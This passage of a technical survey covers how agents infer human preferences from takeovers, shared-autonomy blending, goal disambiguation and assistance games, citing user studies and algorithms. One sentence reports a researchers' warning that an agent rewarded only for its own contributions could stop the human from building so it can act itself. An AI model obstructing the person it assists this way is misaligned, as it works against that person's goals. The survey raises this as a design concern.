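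These results come closest to recovering preferences, but the training used the correct goals. The program adjusted its value functions until they identified the known goal in the training examples, and was then tested on new corrections. The results show that takeovers carry information about goals, but not that an agent could discover an unfamiliar kind of value from takeovers alone. Wang and Fitzgerald also haven't used the learned values to control a robot.

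### People step in after progress stalls

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested an assumption in most models of takeovers, that people respond to the action in front of them. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its values to judge every action. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot had stopped getting closer to success over the preceding steps, or had moved further away. The robot's actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times.

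They propose a rule based on this, in which a takeover has one probability if the value of the robot's situation has risen by less than a threshold $\delta$ over the last $k$ steps, and a lower probability otherwise. The table shows how well three models predicted takeovers in recordings not used to fit the models.

| Model | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers that it predicted |
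|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Responds to a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Responds to stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but its figures imply that people took over at only 17.5% of the steps where progress had stalled and the rule predicted a takeover, and at about 4.6% of the others. An agent can use these rates in the lawn calculation. If progress has stalled under one candidate reward function but not under another, a silent step lowers the first one's probability from 0.5 to only 0.46. It would take about 11 independent silent steps to lower it as much as the attentive owner's single silence did, and neighbouring steps are far from independent. A takeover is still fairly informative and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.79.

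Wang and colleagues found more evidence against the simple model. A program that tracked several features of the robot's motion over time predicted takeovers better than one that tracked only its efficiency. In earlier work with the same recordings, they had found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent, so a person's rate of false alarms isn't fixed.

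The corrections themselves were also poor. After a typical correcting action, even a perfect policy would have needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best action, and about twice as many after a typical action in an ordinary demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant, so even Wang and Fitzgerald's modest assumption that a correction beats the robot's plan would often be wrong for single actions. But Teegavarapu and colleagues measured everything by the task's reward, which counts only success, so some apparent mistakes may have been things the participants wanted, such as a different grip.

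The Q-OIL algorithm handles bad corrections by treating all corrections as suggestions. The agent receives the task's reward plus a small bonus on steps where the person acted, so it tries similar actions and keeps them if they lead to success. A second set of value estimates, learned without the bonus, prevents the agent from also valuing the failures that led to the takeover. Success rates were 10 to 50% higher than with rival methods. Two robot arms trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of the test runs, while the best rival method never succeeded. The agent is given the reward function, so it uses takeovers to learn a policy faster, not to find out what the person values.

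### Late takeovers

People also intervene late, because they take time to react or wait to see whether the agent recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measures the effect of delay alone by using HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of corrections generated by a program. The humanoid's average reward was 4,165 with prompt corrections, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

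The proposed remedy is to ask people after each takeover how late it was, on a scale from 1 (the agent had made a minor mistake) to 4 (the agent had already crashed or could no longer be saved). The method assumes that people take over when the total cost of the last 30 or so steps exceeds their tolerance at the time, and that a later takeover reflects a higher tolerance. If someone with a tolerance of 3 took over in one stretch of driving, and someone with a tolerance of 2 didn't take over in another, the first stretch must have had a higher total cost. If the person who took over had the lower tolerance, the agent can't tell which stretch had the higher cost. The agent learns a cost for each state and action from many such pairs, then trains a policy to keep the cost low while imitating the person's corrections.

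Human supervisors tested this on a simulated four-lane highway.

| Method | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert intervention learning | 100% | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| Learned cost, with a preset tolerance in place of the person's rating | 58% | 706 |
| Learned cost, with the person's rating | 34% | 928 |

Expert intervention learning did worst because it treated the long period without intervention before each late takeover as approval. The gains from the new method were smaller at a roundabout and an intersection.

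The ratings may help for a reason other than delay. They describe how close the car was to crashing, so the person is in effect grading the agent's behaviour and showing directly what they want to avoid. The learned cost isn't quite a reward function, because the training also requires the cost of an action to match its distance from what the expert did, to keep it realistic. Without that requirement, 99% of runs failed, so comparisons based on the timing of takeovers weren't enough by themselves.

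### How a wrong timing model distorts values

Delayed reactions can mislead the agent as well as weaken the evidence. Suppose the cart swerves towards a flower bed, and the owner reacts three steps later, when it is already steering back. An agent that expects instant reactions treats the swerve as approved and lowers the probability that it was bad to 0.17. It then raises the probability that steering back was bad to 0.94. If this keeps happening, the agent will infer that the owner likes swerving and dislikes recovering from it. Spencer and colleagues treat a whole window of steps as bad, which covers the swerve but also the recovery.

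Overestimating someone's attention is sometimes harmless in the long run. Suppose crossing the lawn really is bad and the owner watches half the crossings, but the agent thinks they watch them all. The owner takes over on 40% of crossings, while the agent expects 80% if crossing is bad and 5% if it is fine. The observed rate matches neither prediction, but it fits the first better, so the agent eventually concludes that crossing is bad. If the owner watches less than about 45% of the time, the observed rate fits the second prediction better, and more data makes the agent increasingly certain that the owner doesn't mind.

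An agent that treats the owner's attention as unknown avoids this error. If false alarms never exceed 5%, a takeover rate of 30% can't come from an owner who doesn't mind, so the agent can infer both that crossing is bad and that the owner often isn't looking. But this works only if the agent is right about the limit on false alarms and keeps crossing the lawn long enough to measure the takeover rate.

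### What a stall could reveal that a choice can't

If people do respond to stalled progress, their takeovers might reveal something about their preferences that their choices can't. Potential shaping doesn't change the differences in value between actions in the same state, so it can't affect a takeover that depends only on those differences. But it does change the values of different states relative to each other, and the progress rule depends on those relative values.

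The lane is worth 2 to both people, but the sea is worth 6 to the sea-lover and −2 to the lane-lover. As the car rolls from the lane to the sea, the value rises by 4 for the sea-lover and falls by 4 for the lane-lover. If both followed the progress rule literally, the lane-lover would be more likely to take the wheel, even though the car has nowhere else to go. An agent could then tell the two apart, which it could never do by watching them choose roads. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about switching control, which assumed that people take over only to improve their discounted total.

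Teegavarapu and colleagues' data can't show whether people behave like this. In their tasks only success earned a reward, so whenever the robot stalled, it was also doing worse than it could have. People may have been reacting to that lost opportunity, which potential shaping leaves unchanged. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to test whether people still intervene when their situation gets worse even though the agent is acting optimally.

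## Blended commands in shared autonomy

In shared autonomy, a human and a robot steer the same device at the same time, and the device follows a mixture of their commands. There may be no takeovers to learn from, whereas a takeover would at least show that the person wanted something different from what the agent was doing. Much of the research concerns robot arms for people with severe motor impairments. Moving and turning such an arm freely takes six numbers at once, but a joystick supplies only two, and a headrest with switches only one. The person therefore controls one or two dimensions at a time and presses a button to switch between these sets of dimensions, which are called "control modes".

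Researchers usually simplify the unknown reward function to an unknown goal from a known list, such as the objects on a table. A robot that is supposed to help has to infer the goal before the person reaches it, while an agent that only watched could normally wait and see which goal the person reached.

### One cycle of blending

Many older forms of assistance follow a single formula, as Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, pointed out. At each moment the device executes

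$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,P,$$

where $U$ is the human's command, $P$ is the robot's command for the goal it considers most likely, and $\alpha$ is the robot's weight. Unlike a chance handover, which gives each whole step to one party, blending puts a fraction $\alpha$ of the robot's command into every step. One cycle runs like this:

1. The human's command arrives.
2. The robot updates its probability for each goal.
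3. An arbitration rule turns those probabilities, or some other measure of confidence, into a value of $\alpha$.
4. The device executes the blend, and the human sees the result and gives the next command.

For the second step, Dragan and Srinivasa assume a noisily rational human. In its simplest form, their update compares the person's path with the best path to each goal:

$$P(G\mid \text{path}) \propto P(G)\,e^{-\text{detour}(G)}.$$

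The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching $G$ from the current position, minus the minimum cost of reaching $G$ from the start.

Suppose a cup stands ahead to the left and a jug ahead to the right, both equally likely at first. The path so far is a detour of 0.5 if the person wants the cup and 1.2 if they want the jug. The odds for the cup are $e^{0.7}$ to 1, or about 2 to 1, so its probability is about 0.67. Let the arbitration rule be $\alpha = 2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of the likelier goal. The robot gives no help when the goals are equally likely and takes full control when one goal is certain. Here $\alpha$ is about 1/3. If the person's command is 2 cm/s to the left and 9 cm/s forward, and the robot's is 8 cm/s to the left and 6 cm/s forward, the arm moves at about 4 cm/s to the left and 8 cm/s forward.

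The update can go wrong even with two goals. If the jug stands 10 cm behind the cup, the best path to the jug passes through the cup, so only a prior preference for nearer goals can distinguish them. Any wobble on the way then makes the jug seem more likely. For example, if the cup is 20 cm away and the person is halfway there but 2 cm off the line, the detour is 0.40 cm for the cup but only 0.30 cm for the jug.

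A single $\alpha$ for all six dimensions also gives the robot too much weight in some and too little in others, as Bowman and Zhang point out in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*. They set a separate weight for each dimension.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending provides little help until the robot is fairly sure of the goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, avoid this by planning for all the goals at once. Their robot sees the human's command $u$ and picks the action $a$ with the lowest average cost,

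$$\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a),$$

where $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, $x$ is the current situation, and $Q_g$ is the expected cost of taking $a$ now and helping as well as possible towards $g$ afterwards. With the cup and the jug equally likely, the blending rule above gives $\alpha = 0$. The planner moves the arm forward, because that helps with either goal.

This formula is a shortcut called hindsight optimization. It values each action as if the robot were going to learn the goal at the next step. That makes it fast enough to run 50 times a second, but it also means the robot never acts in order to find out what the person wants.

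The user studies of these methods date from 2012 to 2022, and most had a dozen participants or fewer. In one of the larger studies, by Javdani and colleagues, 23 people used a robot arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. With blending, the predictor's confidence was below its threshold 69% of the time and first reached it after 29.4 seconds on average. The hardest part, turning the fork to face downwards, came before that. With planning, the robot turned the fork straight away because every bite required it. People finished faster with planning than with blending and ranked it higher. In an easier grasping task with ten people, planning was again faster, but people felt less in control and, if anything, preferred blending.

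Both methods need a list of goals and a model of how people steer towards them. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) needs neither. Its "copilot" is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the state of the device and the human's latest command. It trains on a known reward for things like flying steadily and on a signal at the end of each run showing whether the human's task succeeded. The copilot executes the action most similar to the human's command among those whose estimated value is close enough to the best.

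In one study, the copilot helped 12 people land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. Only the human could see the landing site. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The human and copilot together reached the right site more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often.

The copilot learns how to respond when a particular person presses a particular key, but it can learn this without learning why the person wants to land at a particular site. Reddy and colleagues trained one copilot with a simulated pilot that only signalled the direction of the landing site and ignored gravity. That copilot and pilot succeeded together in 46% of runs. Copilots trained with other simulated pilots, or with none, succeeded with this pilot in at most 10% of runs. When the possible goals were known and the model of the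 pilot was roughly right, explicit Bayesian inference of the goal worked better than leaving the network to decode the commands.

### How assistance hides preferences

The better the robot's help, the less the person has to do, and the less evidence their commands provide. Dragan and Srinivasa observed this when eight people used arm movements to guide a robot to one of two objects. In a timid mode, the robot's weight in the blended command rose gradually and never reached 1. In an aggressive mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. When the researchers later ran their predictors on the recorded movements, the predictors identified the right object for significantly more of the time in the timid mode. People had moved less precisely when the robot was doing most of the work. Some followed the robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control, and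 thought it matched their own very well.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, list this loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for robots that share control. The loop can also help the robot. When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. Such a push is strong evidence, but obtaining it this way slows the task. Tasks took 30 seconds longer on average when the robot was wrong, and Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode saves time only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

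When the robot used planning, some people learned to let it do most of the steering. One participant in the grasping study never steered along one of the three axes, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects in that direction. Javdani and colleagues' update uses only the person's commands, so the goal probabilities don't change when the person does nothing. Models of takeovers are designed to use the evidence in a person's inaction, which this update leaves out.

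Leaving the robot's own motion out of the update keeps the robot from treating its own steering as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the robot considers the cup twice as likely as the jug and steers the arm towards it while the person does nothing. If the robot treats the arm's path as the person's, the detour for the jug may grow from 1.2 to 3 while the detour for the cup stays at 0.5. The probability of the cup then rises from 0.67 to 0.92 only because of the robot's steering.

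Preferences about how to reach the goal are even easier to lose. As an invented example, suppose the arm has to carry a full cup past a laptop, by a short route or a wide one. The person always acts optimally and may prefer either route by up to 2 points, with every value equally likely. When the person steers without help, both routes take the same effort, so their choice reveals which one they prefer, however slightly, and gives the agent 1 bit of information.

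Now suppose the robot takes the short route by default, and correcting it takes 1 point of effort. The person corrects it only if they prefer the wide route by more than 1 point, which happens a quarter of the time. Observing whether they correct it gives 0.81 bits of information. Someone who prefers the wide route by half a point now behaves the same as someone who prefers the short one.

As with takeovers, the effort of correcting the robot provides a scale, so a correction also shows that the preference is worth more than 1 point. A robot that sees the person both with and without assistance gets 1.5 bits of information. Each kind of data adds something the other lacks, so a robot that occasionally withheld its help could learn more than one that always gave it. This assumes that the robot knows how much effort a correction takes.

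Schwager and colleagues' adaptive cruise function has the same difficulty. Drivers corrected it less than the fixed version, which suggests that they liked its speeds better, but they may also have tolerated some differences from the speed they wanted because correcting them wasn't worth the effort of pressing the pedal.

### Goals that aren't on the list

A robot with a fixed list of goals interprets everything a person does as a possibly clumsy attempt to reach one of them. Suppose the person wants a sponge, which isn't on the list. Their path would be a detour of 9 if they were heading for the cup and 14 if they were heading for the jug. Neither goal explains the path well, but the probabilities have to add up to one, so the robot assigns the cup a probability of 0.993. Under the rule $\alpha = 2p-1$, it then takes 99% of the control and steers towards the cup.

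The same trouble can arise when people reach a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way. In *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2019) trained a goal predictor on movements in an empty scene and then added obstacles. When people curved around the obstacles, the predictor often picked the wrong object, and they had to "fight" the controller. Assistance sped up the task in the empty scene but slowed it slightly when there were obstacles.

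Oh and colleagues addressed the problem by learning the arbitration rule. After each run, when the goal was known, they calculated how much weight the robot's command should have had at each moment, and trained a network to predict that weight. With more runs, the network learned to leave the person in charge while the goal predictor was wrong.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address the missing goal directly. Their method, confidence-aware shared autonomy, asks of each known goal how well it explains the person's commands, whether or not the other goals do worse. It does this by estimating $\beta$, the person's reliability, separately for each goal:

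$$\hat\beta_G = \frac{\text{time steps}\times\text{dimensions}}{2\,\big(\lambda + \text{detour}(G)\big)}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate from becoming too large. The robot's weight is $1 - 1/\hat\beta_G$, where $G$ is the most likely goal, or zero if $\hat\beta_G$ is below 1.

With five time steps in two dimensions and $\lambda = 1$, the person who wants the sponge has a $\hat\beta$ of 10/20 = 0.5 for the cup and less for the jug, so they keep full control. For someone whose detour to the cup is only 1, $\hat\beta$ is 2.5, and the robot takes 60% of the control.

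If $\hat\beta$ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new task. It uses IRL to learn a cost function from them and adds this to its list. The new entry can be a skill, such as pouring, as well as a place. Sharing control only helps the robot notice when it needs demonstrations, and it goes back to passive observation to learn something new about the person's reward. The learned cost function has all the usual ambiguities of IRL, including potential shaping.

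Eleven people tried the method, using a keyboard to control a simulated arm. When the goal was on the list, the method worked about as well as ordinary blending. When the goal was not on the list, people pressed fewer keys and stayed closer to the intended path than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. They then gave five demonstrations of each new task. Afterwards, they reached the new goal with fewer key presses, though no more accurately, and poured with less effort and smoother movements.

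Ordinary blending also produced smooth movements in the pouring task, but only because it forced people towards the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. It would have seemed successful if smoothness had been the only measure.

The method can't distinguish a new goal from very clumsy steering towards a known one, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, since both lower $\hat\beta$. It can also miss a new goal that lies on the way to a known one. For example, if someone wants a spoon just in front of a known goal, such as a cup, they appear to be steering reliably towards the cup until they try to stop at the spoon.

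### Moving to a more informative place

The robot can arrange the situation so that the person's next command is informative. If the cup and the jug are both far ahead, the person pushes forward to reach either one. If the robot first moves the arm to a point between them, the person has to push left or right. If both goals are equally likely, that push gives 1 bit of information, or 0.53 bits if the interface reverses one push in ten.

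Roboticists had already designed robot movements that make a robot's intentions clear to people. In *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, Gopinath and Argall reversed this idea with "inverse legibility", where the robot tries to draw clearer commands from the person. Their robot does this by selecting the control mode in which the person's next movement should best separate the goals, not by moving the arm. For example, it selects left-right mode when the positions of the cup and the jug differ mainly in that direction.

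Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, tested the idea with eight people, who could ask for such a mode at any time and had to do so at least once per attempt. With the head-operated switches, people pressed significantly fewer buttons. With the joystick, they changed modes by hand less often, but their requests for the mode offset that reduction.

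The disambiguating modes didn't make people faster. The success rate was 92.5% with them and 97.9% when people chose every mode themselves, but there were 14 failures in total, so the difference could be chance. Sometimes people left the suggested mode without giving a command in it, so the robot learned nothing from the switch. Most people still preferred having the option.

A later version also moves the arm. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, give every possible state $s$ of the arm, including its control mode, the score

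$$D(s) = I(\text{next command};\,\text{goal}\mid s) \;-\; \lambda\sum_g b(g)\,\lVert g - s\rVert .$$

The first term is the number of bits that the next command is expected to provide about the goal, allowing for slips of the hand and noise in the interface. The second is the average distance from the arm to the goals, which keeps the robot from moving far from all of them just to get a more informative command.

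The human and robot take turns. On the human's turn, the robot blends the commands as usual and updates its probabilities. On its own turn, the robot moves to the state with the highest score if it is still too uncertain, and otherwise towards the most likely goal. In a study with nine people, disambiguation significantly reduced mode switches, human turns and completion time, and the robot contributed more to the movement. In these tasks, the informative moves therefore saved more time than they took, unlike the 2020 mode selection.

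These moves provide coverage, but when the goal is on the list, they mainly help identify it sooner, since it would eventually have been clear from the person's destination. Similarly, the timing of corrections helped Wang and colleagues identify a goal only until the arm had nearly reached it.

Javdani and colleagues deliberately left out moves made only to gather information. They argue that people give commands continuously anyway, and cite earlier findings that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Even without such moves, one participant in the grasping study disliked the feeling that the planner had "a mind of its own". A robot that moves sideways to learn something may well seem even stranger, particularly to someone who can correct it only by turning their head to press a switch.

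Disambiguation also depends on the robot's list of goals including the one the person wants. If the person wants the sponge and it isn't on the list, moving the arm to a point between the cup and the jug doesn't help. The person will push toward the sponge, and the robot will count the push as evidence for the cup or the jug. Combining disambiguation with a check on the list could prevent this. The robot would first check that some known goal explains the person's commands so far, and only then move the arm to tell the goals apart.

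## Assistance games, where human and agent act for one reward

A robot that moves its arm to a more informative place is doing all the work of making the person's next command clear. The person could do some of that work too, by choosing actions that show what they want. An assistance game is a model in which it can pay them to do so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game under the name cooperative IRL. It goes like this:

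1. Chance draws the reward parameters $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the result.
2. At each step, human and agent see the state of the world, and each picks an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$, and each sees what the other did. The agent doesn't see the reward.
4. The world moves to its next state, and the players choose again.

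The agent aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If a person gets coffee every morning, the agent should learn to make coffee for them rather than to want coffee for itself. Neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning itself, so they teach or learn only when doing so increases their shared reward.

Several earlier schemes are assistance games, including Kosoy's delegative IRL. Interactive IRL is similar, but its human ignores that the agent is learning, while the human in an assistance game accounts for it.

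### One planner and one belief

Planning for two players is extremely hard when each knows something the other doesn't, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, which only the human knows. The human sees everything the agent sees, so the human can work out what the agent believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the agent and a rule that gives the human's action for each possible $\theta$. The coordinator then sees what the human does and updates its belief about $\theta$. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner sees only part of the state, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current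 state and the agent's belief about $\theta$.

The problem is still hard. With three human actions and ten possible reward functions, the coordinator has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. The solution also describes the best two players could do if they had agreed on their policies before the human saw $\theta$, which real people and agents usually can't do.

### Paperclips and staples

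Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which teaching beats expert demonstration. A person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items, and then the agent makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

IRL usually assumes an expert, who here would consider only their own two items. They would make two of whichever kind they prefer, and one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 1/2. An agent that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that $\theta$ is above 1/2, with a mean of 3/4. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average, whereas 50 of each would always be worth 50. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

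A person who knows how the agent will respond can compare the totals.

| Person makes | Agent then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |

The last row is best when $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. For example, a person with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. Making one of each lowers the value of their own two items by 0.02 but raises the value of the agent's items from 45.9 to 50.

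The agent's responses remain best when the person chooses like this, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert demonstration isn't always the human's best response to an agent that expects it.

Under the new rule, the person makes one of each with probability 10/92 and two of either kind with probability 41/92 each. Their choice carries 1.39 bits of information about $\theta$, compared with 1 bit from an expert. The order of moves and the available options are unchanged, so the choice carries more information only because the person knows that the agent will act on what it learns.

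### The optimum needn't reveal the reward

The person could convey even more information by making two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. The three choices would then be equally likely and carry 1.58 bits, the most that three options can carry. But the average reward would be lower than with no teaching.

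| How the person chooses | Bits about $\theta$ | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Like an expert | 1 | 69.00 |
| As in the equilibrium | 1.39 | 69.27 |
| By equal thirds | 1.58 | 68.11 |

Somebody with $\theta = 0.35$ would then make one of each and get 50 of each from the agent, although they would much rather have 90 staples. An agent that knew $\theta$ exactly from the start would raise the average only to 69.28. The equilibrium therefore achieves nearly all the available reward, even though the agent cannot distinguish somebody who values paperclips at 0.6 from somebody who values them at 1. It doesn't need to, because it makes 90 paperclips for both.

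In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said an attractive feature of assistance games is that the agent learns only the values relevant to what it can do. For example, an agent that can only design computer chips will learn what the person wants from chips, but not the rest of their values, without being told that its task is narrow. He also suggested that whatever remains unknown at the optimum shows what the human can't communicate in that setting, and so where the agent would need more interaction before deployment.

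Potential shaping is an extreme case. On the original roads, neither the sea-lover nor the lane-lover would gain anything by teaching the agent which of the two they are. They would gain from it only if the agent could change where the lane leads.

### Teaching in a grid world

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a longer demonstration on a grid. The reward is the sum of 3 or 10 smooth hills and hollows whose locations both players know, and $\theta$ gives their heights and depths. The human drives for the first half of the time while the agent watches. The agent estimates $\theta$ by IRL, then starts from a random square and drives for the second half.

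An expert human heads straight for the highest point and stays there, so the agent learns where that point is but little else. The instructive human chooses the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ measures how much time the path spends near each hill or hollow, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average the agent would expect from somebody with reward parameters $\theta$. The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the agent, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to avoid that. If there are two high points, the instructive human visits both.

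Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, instructive demonstrations did better than expert ones on three measures that were only weakly related to one another. They led to less regret, to estimates that were closer to the true rewards, and to more accurate predictions of how somebody with those rewards would behave. The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, presumably because one short path can't provide much information about ten features.

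The agent learned best when it assumed the human was fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected random driving, it learned nothing from any path. If it expected perfect driving, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human's path could not distinguish between them.

A program played the human throughout, and it gave only one demonstration. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked whether the single demonstration could explain the result. It may explain part of the result, because an expert who started from many different squares would end up on different hills and so show the agent more without trying to teach.

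### Does it matter that the agent has different abilities?

Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that in the paperclip example the person can make 2 items and the agent up to 100, and asked whether the result depends on this difference. In that example it does. If the agent had the same three options as the person, it could copy whatever the person made, and no approach would do better than the person acting as an expert and the agent copying them.

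The navigation experiment shows that a difference in available moves isn't needed in general, because the human and agent there have the same moves. The agent starts somewhere else, so copying the human's path isn't enough. In an invented example, a visit to the garden is worth 3 points to someone, a visit to the hall is worth 0, and a visit to the kitchen is worth either 2 or −2, with equal probability. They visit one room, and then the agent visits one on their behalf, but by then the garden is locked. An expert always picks the garden, so the agent can't tell whether to choose the kitchen, and the total averages 3. If somebody who likes the kitchen goes there instead, they lose a point on their own visit, but the agent follows them and earns 2. This raises the average total to 3.5.

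Teaching therefore helps when the human's own best action gives the agent no information about a choice it will face. This can happen when the agent has different abilities, starts in a different place, or finds that the world has changed since the human acted.

### Learning and helping at once

In all these examples, the agent first watches and then acts alone, but the general game doesn't separate watching from acting. On the podcast TalkRL, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah contrasted such games with systems that have one module to work out what the human wants and another to do it. In a 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues argued for combining these two functions, using a model that Shah credits to cooperative IRL and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues.

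An agent that plans learning and acting together can always choose to learn first and act later, so with the same human, its best plan can't be worse than that of an agent that has to learn first. It can be better for at least two reasons. The agent can start work that is useful whatever the human wants, such as digging the foundations of a house before it knows the shape of the roof. It can also delay asking questions until it sees which ones matter.

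Suppose an agent doesn't know ten of a person's preferences about how a job is done. Only one will turn out to matter, and the agent can't predict which. Each question subtracts 1 point for the person's effort, and getting the important preference wrong subtracts 5. A guess is wrong half the time. An agent that has to ask all its questions before starting should ask none, because each question loses 1 point and saves only 0.25 on average. It guesses instead and loses 2.5 points on average. An agent that can ask during the job waits until the issue comes up, asks one question and loses only 1 point, without having to learn the other nine preferences.

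In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two programs trained together in a small grid world had to collect objects of one kind and avoid another, but only the first knew which kind to collect. The programs learned to combine learning with helping, and together they earned more reward than the first could earn alone. When movement was penalized, the second program earned more of the reward than the first. This is consistent with the first program showing which objects to collect and leaving much of the collecting to the second.

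*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) compared a program that assisted while it learned with one that inferred the reward by IRL and then took over the task completely. The IRL program gathered reward faster at first, but the count started only after it had observed 30 interactions. Its early lead isn't clear evidence for learning before acting, because the count leaves out the time it spent learning.

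### Building houses with 10^400 possible plans

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than $10^{400}$. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person follows a plan to build a house on a grid of 1,100 positions, and the agent helps without seeing the plan. Every change that brings the grid closer to the plan earns both of them 1 point, whoever makes it, and every change that takes it further away loses them both 1 point.

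Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and look for the agent's best response, a problem that Shah and colleagues had shown to be a POMDP for the agent alone. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Most of the agent's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the agent only for its own changes helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because such an agent, unlike one that shares the human's reward, could gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

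Their own algorithm separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search program uses both predictions to plan. The table shows how the agents did with a simulated human on houses they hadn't seen in training.

| Agent | Share of house completed | Building actions by the human | Share of house built by the agent |
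|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, most helpful version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The agent also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an agent trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When somebody broke one or two wrong blocks, the agent often worked out the mistake and removed the other wrong blocks.

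The assistant's success with real people depended on the simulated human used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared several models with the recordings. Two models chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human that most IRL theory assumes. Both predicted people's actions far worse than models that imitated the recordings. In three minutes, the reward-maximising models completed about 80% of a house and the imitating models about 9%, while people completed 25%. The researchers settled on a model that plans ahead but stays close to imitated behaviour. It completed 26%.

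This agent has to infer the plan to help, so it learns about the reward. But the simulated human doesn't adapt to the agent, so training optimizes only the agent's policy. Any participants who taught the agent on purpose did so on their own initiative.

### Working out a shared code

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides algorithms for both the human and the agent. In each of $T$ rounds, the human has a need that the agent can't see. The human acts, the agent sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The human's needs can change from round to round, but not in response to what either player does.

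Even small games of this kind have a huge number of possible policy pairs. With ten needs and five actions for each player, there are $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching them all by exploiting diminishing returns. A pair of policies can be treated as a list of human actions, each with one agent response. A new entry helps only with needs that it serves better than the existing entries do, so the more entries there are, the less each new one adds.

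Over a large number of rounds $T$, the players are sure to earn nearly $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed phrasebook would have earned. The shortfall from this 63% grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 points, ignoring constants. If the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the agent, the shortfall grows only like $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 points. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP, which computer scientists consider very unlikely. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games may be easier.

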